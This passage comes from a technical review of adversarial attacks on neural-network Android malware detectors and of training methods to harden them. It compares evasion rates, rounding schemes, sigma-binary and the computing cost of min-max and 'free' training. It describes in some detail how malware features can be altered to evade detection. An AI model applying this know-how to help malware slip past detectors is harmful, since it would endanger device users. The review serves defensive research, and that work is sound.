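| Malscan, 2023 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 |

The training attack almost never succeeds in any row, while the attacks that add one feature at a time get between 39 and 91 percent of malware past the detector. Masked greedy addition exposed the same weakness on Windows programs, where it succeeded 35.0 percent of the time, but the weakness is worse on Android. These attacks only add features, so removals can't explain their success.

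BGA's 89.0 percent evasion rate on Malscan is odd, because BGA hardly evades rFGSM-trained detectors on the other data. Li and colleagues don't explain the exception. BGA's threshold may have let only a few features through on this detector, in which case the attack would have made only small changes. Counting the features BGA added would show whether this happened.

Both studies also trained detectors with a mixture of maximizers, which runs several gradient attacks on each malware sample and trains on the version with the highest loss. These detectors had much lower evasion rates under masked greedy addition: 8.0 and 7.8 percent in the 2020 study, and 12.4 percent on Drebin and 22.7 percent on Malscan in the 2023 study. This is probably because one attack in the mixture changes only the feature with the largest derivative at each step, so the network trains on small changes as well as the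 large ones that sign steps produce.

On Malscan, the mixture-trained detector flagged 8.8 percent of benign apps as malware, compared with 5.5 percent for the rFGSM-trained detector. This higher false positive rate may account for part of its advantage on that dataset. False positives can't explain its advantage on Drebin, where it had slightly fewer of them (3.1 against 3.4 percent) and still resisted small additions far better.

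### Combined attacks and imitation

An attacker can also combine methods. Li and Li ran four gradient attacks on each of 800 malware samples and kept the version of each with the highest loss. They repeated this for up to five rounds, starting each round from the previous result. In the strongest version they added a fifth attack, which also moves the malware towards regions of the feature space where benign apps are common.

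They also tried mimicry, which needs no gradients. It changes the malware to resemble each of 30 benign apps as far as the rules allow, then checks whether any of the 30 results evades the detector. The next table gives evasion rates in percent.

| Attack | Drebin, rFGSM training | Drebin, mixture training | Androzoo, rFGSM training | Androzoo, mixture training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four gradient attacks | 69.9 | 28.9 | 62.8 | 57.8 |
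| The same, up to five rounds | 77.3 | 34.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Five rounds with the fifth attack | 95.5 | 36.9 | 96.9 | 80.9 |
| Mimicry of 30 benign apps | 37.9 | 19.6 | 97.3 | 77.1 |

On Drebin, mixture training still helps a great deal against the strongest attack. On Androzoo it helps much less, and mimicry is more effective than every gradient attack against the rFGSM-trained detector, so testing with gradient attacks alone would have overstated that detector's robustness. Li and Li suggest that the malware in Androzoo has features closer to those of benign apps.

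Li and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets when they used a repeated mixture of three gradient attacks. The attack evaded the rFGSM-trained detector 56.6 percent of the time on Drebin and 98.4 percent on Malscan. The rates were 30.4 and 52.9 percent for mixture training, and 11.3 and 16.6 percent for their own defense, PAD.

PAD computes its convex measure of unusual programs with a second network, so an attacker has to get past two networks at once. For this combined problem, Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the training search can fall short. Let $J_0$ be the attacker's objective at the original malware, $J_T$ its value after $T$ steps and $J^*$ the best possible value. If the objective is smooth and strongly concave, then with $d$ features

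$$\frac{J^*-J_T}{J^*-J_0}\ \le\ e^{-cT/d}, \qquad 0 < c \le 1.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the curvature of the two networks. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the right side is at least $e^{-0.01}$, or 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at most 1 percent of the possible gain. Guaranteeing half the gain would take at least 6,900 steps. The search may do much better in practice, but the theorem gives little reason to expect a stronger attack to fail. The networks also don't fully meet the theorem's condition, because measurements on Malscan showed that the objective was not concave in some directions.

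### The same attacks with more steps

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi suspected that earlier tests were too weak because those tests used few steps and the same settings for every defense. They attacked eight detectors on Malscan, using all 3,104 malicious samples in the test set. One detector had no defense, and two had rFGSM and mixture training. Four added a second model to recognize modified malware, without hardening the malware detector itself. The eighth was PAD. They gave each gradient attack up to 10,000 steps and tuned it to each detector.

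The *PAD* study also includes several of these attacks, so the results can be compared. The evasion rates below are percentages for rFGSM-trained detectors on Malscan. Small differences mean little because each group trained its own network.

| Attack | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 0.8 | 85.5 |
| Steps in proportion to the gradient | 36.1 | 89.2 |
| Steps in the largest derivative only | 94.0 | 80.0 |
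| Mimicry | 60.1 | 83.9 |
| Strongest attack in the study | 98.4 | 99.45 |

The first row shows the sign-step attack, which rFGSM training also uses, apart from the rounding. In 2023 it ran for 100 steps, and the detector missed no more malware than it did without an attack. In 2025, with more steps, tuned settings and better rounding, the attack evaded the detector 85.5 percent of the time. A detector that resists its training attack in one test can therefore fail against a more careful run of nearly the same attack.

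The last row gives context for the 99.45 percent. By 2023, a combined attack with no limit on changes had already made the rFGSM-trained detector fail almost completely. The 2025 study also shows how few changes are enough, and it finds much larger weaknesses in the other hardened detectors.

### How sigma-binary keeps its changes few

The strongest attack in the 2025 study is sigma-binary, which looks for the smallest set of changes that evades the detector. Let $\delta_j$ be the change to feature $j$ in the relaxation, and $v$ the lead of the "malicious" score over the "benign" one. For a detector without a second model, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi minimize

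$$\max(v,\,-\kappa)\ +\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_j^2}{\delta_j^2+\sigma}.$$

The first term falls until the "benign" score leads by $\kappa$ and then stays constant, so a larger lead does not help the attack. The second is a smooth count of the changed features. With $\sigma = 0.01$, an unchanged feature contributes 0 to the sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.5, and a full flip contributes 0.99. Many small changes therefore add more to the sum than a few large ones.

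At each step, the attack does the following:

1. Move against the gradient of this objective and clip every feature to its permitted range.
2. Cancel all changes smaller than a cutoff. Raise the cutoff if the current point evades the detector, and lower it otherwise.
3. Round the result to bits, and save it if it evades the detector with fewer changes than any earlier result.

After the objective has settled, the attack varies $\kappa$ so that the search moves back and forth across the decision boundary. This gives the attack more solutions to round, which helps because a solution that only just evades the detector may no longer evade it after rounding.

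rFGSM rounds once, at the end, whereas sigma-binary tests a rounded vector at every step, as BGA and BCA do. It thus combines the long relaxed search of one family with the direct checks of the other.

### What naive rounding costs an attack

Sigma-binary uses prioritized rounding, the newer scheme mentioned earlier. It sorts the features by how far the relaxed search moved them, then flips them one at a time in that order until the detector labels the malware benign. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also mention each feature's importance to the detector when they describe the scheme, but the published algorithm sorts only by the size of the change.

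Suppose that $v = 0.9$ for the original malware and that adding any of ten absent features would lower $v$ by 0.3. A search for the smallest overall change might end with all ten at 0.31, where $v = -0.03$. Rounding at 0.5 adds none of them, so the attack fails. Evasion needs at least four features. Random rounding adds about three on average, and it adds at least four 38 percent of the time. Prioritized rounding adds four and stops.

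To measure the effect on real detectors, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi rounded the results of two continuous attacks in several ways. The sigma-zero attack is designed to change few features. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the overall distance, which tends to produce many small fractional changes like those in the example. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with prioritized rounding and with the better of fixed and random rounding.

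| Detector | Sigma-zero, prioritized | Sigma-zero, next best | Carlini–Wagner, prioritized | Carlini–Wagner, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.00 | 94.88 | 100.00 | 49.45 |
| rFGSM training | 85.95 | 78.64 | 68.36 | 26.10 |
| Mixture training | 92.56 | 81.31 | 65.37 | 37.18 |
| PAD | 79.64 | 69.91 | 36.82 | 8.25 |

Naive rounding weakens sigma-zero by 7 points and Carlini–Wagner by 42 against the rFGSM-trained detector. Rounding weakens an attack most when the attack leaves many features at small fractions. Random rounding, which rFGSM uses, did worst of the three rounding methods on sigma-zero's results.

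The comparison slightly favors prioritized rounding, which checks the detector's output after every flip, while random rounding uses a single draw. In the example above, taking the best of ten random draws would succeed 99 percent of the time.

The results suggest that dFGSM and rFGSM, which round naively, may discard a good relaxed solution in the last step. This can make a detector look safer than it is when they are used as attacks, and when they are used as inner maximizers, it may mean the detector trains on easier examples than the search found, or on the original malware. How much this matters in training is uncertain, because sign steps can carry many features all the way to 0 or 1, where every rounding scheme gives the same result. The harm from rounding may therefore be closer to that for sigma-zero than to that for Carlini–Wagner.

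Prioritized rounding would need a change for use in training, because it stops as soon as the detector fails, whereas an inner maximizer should find the highest loss. It could instead continue down the sorted list and keep the version with the highest loss. That would also produce versions with few additions, which rFGSM training seems to lack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested the scheme only in attacks, so whether it would train a better detector is unknown.

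### Ten changes, fifty changes and no limit

The next table gives sigma-binary's evasion rates, in percent, for different perturbation budgets. The attacker knows everything about each detector, including PAD's second network. The last column gives the median number of changes among successful attacks.

| Detector | False positives | At most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
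|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.13 | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| rFGSM training | 6.45 | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| Mixture training | 9.61 | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD | 10.43 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

With a budget of 10 changes, rFGSM training cuts the evasion rate from 94.75 to 51.35 percent and raises the median number of changes from 4 to 10. The four defenses that only add a second model barely help, with evasion rates of 91 to 97 percent at 10 changes and 100 percent at 50. The rFGSM-trained detector also has the lowest false positive rate of the three hardened detectors, so its disadvantage might be smaller at equal false positive rates.

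Few attackers have a copy of the detector, which also helps the defense. When Li and Li computed their strongest combined attack on other detectors, it got only 4.5 percent of Drebin malware and 10.9 percent of Androzoo malware past the rFGSM-trained ones. But the attack that pulls malware towards common benign apps, computed the same way, got 51.4 percent of Androzoo malware past them, so secrecy doesn't protect the detector reliably. PAD gains more from secrecy, since sigma-binary's evasion rate against it falls to 3.32 percent if the attacker doesn't know about the second network.

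Still, an attacker can easily make ten changes, since many of these features are single entries in an app's manifest or calls that the app never has to execute. A detector that misses half of all malware after ten such changes isn't robust at small budgets, even if it is much better than an undefended one.

When attacks have no limit on the number of changes, some failures may be unavoidable, because no training method can separate malware from a benign app if enough additions make the two identical. Such attacks can also make very large changes. In tests by Li and Li, a sign-step attack on an undefended detector changed 2,773 features on average, and a real app altered that much might not work or might stand out in other ways.

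This argument doesn't help rFGSM training much, because sigma-binary rarely needs large changes to evade it. The attack succeeds 99.45 percent of the time without a limit on changes and 92.01 percent of the time with at most 50. The case for partial robustness is stronger for mixture training, since a third of the successful attacks on it need more than 50 changes. Mixture training has the lowest evasion rate of the three at limits of 10 and 50 changes, while PAD has the lowest without a limit.

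### Removals and working apps

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't specify which features sigma-binary may remove. Their rounding algorithm can set a feature to 0, and they give each feature a permitted range but don't list the ranges. They also don't say whether their version of rFGSM training included removals, as the earlier Android versions did. If the training used only additions, part of the 99.45 percent would fall outside its threat model.

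Comparing two similar attacks from the earlier studies gives an idea of how much removals matter. Both change one feature at a time, but masked greedy addition only adds features, while the gradient attack that follows the largest derivative can also remove them. In the 2020 study, allowing removals raised the evasion rate against rFGSM training from 41.5 to 58.5 percent on Drebin, but only from 61.0 to 62.1 percent on Androzoo. In the 2023 study, the rate rose from 52.0 to 55.5 percent on Drebin and from 90.9 to 94.0 percent on Malscan. The 2023 and 2025 studies both excluded features that are easy to modify, such as component names in the 2023 study. Removals therefore probably account for only a small part of sigma-binary's success.

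A feature vector can evade a detector even if the app rebuilt from it doesn't work. Li and colleagues rebuilt modified apps and ran 100 from each dataset in an emulator. On Drebin, 80 of the 100 original apps passed an automatic test of their behavior, and 65 to 68 passed after modification. On Malscan, the number fell from 76 to between 58 and 65. Modification therefore broke roughly 15 to 24 percent of the working apps. If a quarter of sigma-binary's modified apps also broke, its evasion rate against rFGSM training at 50 changes would still be about 69 percent.

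Attacks on actual files gave similar results. Li and Li also disguised apps with a public obfuscation tool, without using any knowledge of the detectors. On Drebin, at most about 3 percent of the disguised malware evaded the rFGSM-trained detector. On Androzoo, a combination of four techniques evaded it 65.5 percent of the time, although the percentages match counts out of only 29 apps. Herzog and colleagues cite earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, who transplanted code from benign apps into malware and obtained an evasive app for every malware sample in all four settings they studied. Defenders therefore cannot depend on the difficulty of building real apps to stop attackers, though it may slow them down.

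### Newer training attacks

Recent work hardens detectors with other attacks. *DeepTrust* adapts a faster form of adversarial training to binary features. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two newer training attacks, neither of which is rFGSM. One learns a general policy for modifying malware, and the other optimizes each sample separately, as the four 2018 methods do. Detectors trained with the learned policy were robust against both attacks, and their robustness carried over to the attack they had not trained on better than that of detectors trained with the per-sample attack. *REPLICANT* attributes this to the policy trying many routes to evasion as it learns, which gives the detector more varied training examples.

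This resembles the 2018 argument for coverage, but the variety comes from a different source. rFGSM varies only the rounding at the end of one search path, so its examples can differ without representing different ways to evade the detector. The detectors in the Android studies almost perfectly resisted attacks that followed that path, but most of the malware in those studies could still evade them by a different path.

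## What the inner search costs

A developer can train against more kinds of attack by searching more thoroughly, but the search already takes most of the computation in min-max training. The four 2018 methods use almost the same amount of computation per step, so the practical comparison is what each achieves with its steps.

### The work for one malware sample

A search consists of forward passes, which compute the loss of a vector, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. With $k = 50$, ALFA-group's code does the following work for each malware sample:

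| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Changes in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| dFGSM, rFGSM | 52 | 50 | every feature, by up to 0.02 |
| BGA | 51 | 49 | every feature that passes the threshold |
| BCA, masked greedy addition | 51 | 49 | usually one feature |

The rounding methods use their two extra forward passes to compute the loss of the original malware and of the rounded result. The bit-flip methods need one fewer gradient because their first round only evaluates the starting vector. The totals, 102 and 100 passes, differ by 2 percent.

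The methods differ much more in how many features they can change per step. In the earlier example, BGA adds about 3,600 imports in its first step, while BCA would need 3,600 gradients to add as many. Training with searches that long would take 72 times as much work as training with 50 steps. GRAMS avoids most of this work by doubling the number of changes after each success. For small attacks, however, BCA's 49 flips are more than enough, since Sigma-binary needs a median of only 10 changes to evade an rFGSM-trained detector.

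BCA can also waste computation, because the code keeps computing the same gradient after a sample's vector stops changing. Dropping the sample from the search at that point would save this work without affecting the result.

### The work for the whole experiment

With 11,400 malware samples and 150 passes, the searches of a rounding method need

$$11{,}400 \times 150 \times 50 = 85.5 \text{ million}$$

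gradient evaluations, counting one for each sample at each step. Natural training needs one per file per pass, which makes 3.42 million for all 22,800 files. Min-max training needs these too, because it still has to update the weights, so its total is 88.9 million, or 26 times the cost of natural training.

The ratio depends on how much of the training data is malware. If $q$ is the malware share, min-max training costs about

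$$1 + qk$$

times as much as natural training. Half of the 2018 files are malware, which gives $1 + 0.5 \times 50 = 26$. In the version of Drebin that Li and colleagues used, malware makes up 12 percent of the apps, so a 50-step search raises the cost only about sevenfold.

These figures exclude validation. After every pass, ALFA-group's code also attacks the 3,800 malware samples in the validation set, which adds 28.5 million gradient evaluations, a third as many as the training searches use. It also attacks the test set at least once every ten passes. Validating against the attack only after every fifth pass would remove most of the extra computation but could miss the best stopping point.

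### Why the count is not a running time

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained all six networks on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, but they give no running times. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi say that PAD has a significant computational overhead, but they don't give measured times either. Operation counts allow a fair comparison of searches on the same network, but they predict training time poorly.

One reason is that a graphics card processes many samples at once. The 2018 code attacks eight malware samples together, so its 85.5 million evaluations take 10.7 million consecutive gradient computations. The searches would last about three hours if each computation took one millisecond, and about 15 hours if each took five. Li and colleagues trained on Malscan with batches of 128 apps. Their rFGSM training needs about 28 million evaluations, a third of the 2018 number, but only about 440,000 consecutive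 computations, about 4% as many. Each evaluation also takes less computation because their network has 2.0 million weights instead of 7.0 million.

In the 2018 network, 97 percent of the weights connect the 22,761 inputs to the first hidden layer. When BCA adds one import, that layer's values before activation change only by the import's 300 weights. A program could add these weights to the previous values instead of recomputing the whole layer, which would remove almost all the arithmetic from the forward pass and nearly halve the arithmetic of each step. The released code recomputes the layer each time. The rounding methods couldn't use this shortcut because they may change every feature at every step.

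### Free adversarial training

Ordinary min-max training uses the 50 gradients from each search only to change the malware, then computes one more to update the weights. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training, developed for images, needs less computation because it uses each backward pass to update both the input and the weights. *DeepTrust* adapts this method to binary features.

The saving comes from a calculation that both gradients share. Let $W$ be the weights of the first layer, and let $u$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's weighted sums. A backward pass through the later layers gives $u$, and then

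$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = u\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top}u.$$

The first expression tells training how to change the weights, and the second tells the attack which features to change.

Let $\delta$ record the attack's changes, with 1 for an addition, −1 for a removal and 0 for no change, and let $b$ be the largest number of features that it may change. Training starts with $\delta = 0$ and repeats these steps $m$ times on each batch before moving to the next:

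1. Add $\delta$ to the apps' vectors and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradients at the modified vectors, and update the weights.
3. Select $b$ features, either at random or by the size of their input gradients, and write $\gamma$ for the vector that is 1 for these features and 0 for the rest.
4. Update the changes by $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \mathrm{sgn}(\partial L/\partial x)\odot\gamma$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
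5. If $\delta$ now changes more than $b$ features, reset randomly chosen ones to 0 until $b$ remain. Clip $\delta$ to the range from −1 to 1.

To compensate for the repetition, training makes $m$ times fewer passes through the data, so it uses the same number of weight updates and gradient evaluations as natural training. *DeepTrust* trains for ten epochs on about 60,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious, which takes about 600,000 gradient evaluations. A separate 50-step search on the malware would add about 3 million.

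"Free" is an exaggeration for malware detectors, though, because natural training never computes $W^{\top}u$, which is a large multiplication in a network with a very wide input layer. On the 2018 network, it would increase the arithmetic of natural training by about 48 percent. rFGSM training would still need about 17 times as much arithmetic there as free training. The published pseudocode also puts the weight update between the two gradients. Read literally, this requires a second pass at the new weights, but a comment about updating $\delta$ "with computed gradients" suggests that one pass provides both gradients.

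The method resembles BGA but uses a fixed number of flips instead of a threshold. It needs no rounding because the modified vectors contain only zeros and ones. But as in GRAMS, selecting features by absolute gradient can waste some of the $b$ selections on changes that clipping cancels.

A more basic weakness is that the attack takes only one step between weight updates, so it never searches thoroughly against any one version of the network. It partly makes up for this by carrying $\delta$ from one batch to the next, but $\delta$ then holds changes it chose for other apps.

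### What the cheaper training achieves

*DeepTrust* tested its detectors against an attacker who can query them and see their confidence scores. The table gives percentages, including evasion rates for different limits on the number of changed features. All the hardened networks select features by gradient size.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
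| Natural training | 0.4 | 24.6 | 84.7 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| Free training, $m=2$, $b=75$ | 1.1 | 18.6 | 68.6 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| Free training, $m=2$, $b=100$ | 1.6 | 15.8 | 62.3 | 82.4 | 90.4 |
| Free training, $m=10$, $b=100$, softened labels | 1.7 | 19.8 | 53.0 | 73.4 | 87.6 |
| Full *DeepTrust* system | 1.0 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 66.2 | 80.1 |

Free training clearly helps against 25 changes but does little against 100. *DeepTrust* reports a gain of 247 percent at 25 changes, but in the table detection rises from 15.3 to 37.7 percent. The new rate is 2.47 times the old one, which is a gain of 147 percent.

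Even this improvement may not come entirely from the training method. The hardened networks flag more benign apps, and the last two rows include other defences. Softened labels mix the true label with another classifier's prediction, and the full system passes an app through several networks in sequence. A second network, also trained with $m=2$ and $b=75$, had a different architecture and a false positive rate of only 0.4 percent. Its evasion rate at 25 changes was 83.0 percent, hardly better than with natural training.

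More repetition isn't always better. With $m = 10$ and $b$ at 75 or 100, some networks detected less than half of even unmodified malware. *DeepTrust* suggests that such aggressive changes produce unrealistic apps that the network can't learn from. The network with softened labels used $m = 10$ and $b = 100$ without this problem, so the right setting seems to depend on the rest of the training.

*DeepTrust* doesn't compare free training with rFGSM or another multi-step search on the same data, so the robustness lost by searching less is unknown. With the computation used to train one rFGSM network in the 2018 experiment, a developer could train about 17 networks by the free method, enough to try several settings and measure how much robustness varies between random seeds.

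### More steps, more starts or more maximizers

A developer who can compute 150 gradients per malware sample could run one search of 150 steps, three searches of 50 steps from different starting points, or three different maximizers with 50 steps each. All three options take about the same amount of compute, but they address different weaknesses.

Extra steps help masked greedy addition because each one lets it add another import. They help rFGSM less if the step size stays at 0.02, because 50 steps are already enough to take a feature that rises at every step to 1. BGA may spend extra steps alternating between the same two vectors. The 2018 experiment used 50 steps throughout, so it doesn't show whether longer searches train better detectors.

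Random restarts can find features that help only in combination, which more steps from the original malware may never reach. The 2018 experiment didn't include random restarts, so the best evidence comes from the GRAMS variant with ten extra starting points. The detector trained with it had a low evasion rate but also missed more unmodified malware. Ten full searches take ten times as much computation as one, while rounding one rFGSM result ten times with new thresholds adds nine forward passes, or about 9 percent more computation.

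The evidence is strongest for using several maximizers. Li and colleagues trained one detector with rFGSM, which took 50 gradients per malware sample, and another with a mixture of three gradient attacks, which took 150. They then attacked both with the same kind of mixture, once and in five successive rounds. The table gives the evasion rates in percent.

| Training | Gradients per sample | Drebin, one round | Drebin, five rounds | Malscan, one round | Malscan, five rounds |
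|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 50 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 98.4 |
| Mixture of three attacks | 150 | 19.4 | 30.4 | 38.2 | 52.9 |

Mixture training does far better in every column, but it also has three times the search budget and trains on the kind of attack used in the test. An rFGSM-trained detector with 150 steps would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra computation. The variety of steps is the more likely explanation, because the rFGSM-trained detector in this study resisted sign steps almost perfectly but failed against other kinds. However, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's longer, tuned sign-step attack did evade an rFGSM-trained detector, so more training steps might have helped too.

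Mixture training is less effective against an attacker who repeats the search. In the five-round results, repetition raises the evasion rate against mixture training by 11 points on Drebin and 15 on Malscan, compared with less than 2 points on either dataset against PAD.

At every step, PAD considers three possible moves and keeps the best one, instead of running three complete attacks and keeping the best result. All three moves can use the same gradient, so a step needs one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, plus three forward passes to score the moves. By this count, PAD takes five passes per step, compared with six for three separate attacks, although it also has to run its second network. PAD can also switch between large and small changes within a single search.

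Choosing one maximizer at random for each batch would take even less computation, no more than a single method, but mixing maximizers did not fully protect the RC defence from GRAMS in the 2019 competition.

### Computation for testing

An attacker can search much longer than a developer can during training, because the attacker needs to search only once per program. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attacks took up to 10,000 steps on each of 3,104 malware samples, or up to about 31 million gradient evaluations per run. Using 10,000 steps in the 2018 training loop would take 17 billion gradient evaluations.

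Developers have the same advantage when they test a finished detector. The 30 attack runs behind the 2018 evasion table took about 5.7 million gradient evaluations, less than 7 percent of the number used by the searches in training one detector with rFGSM. Raising every test from 50 to 500 steps would bring the total to 57 million, still fewer than training that one detector took.
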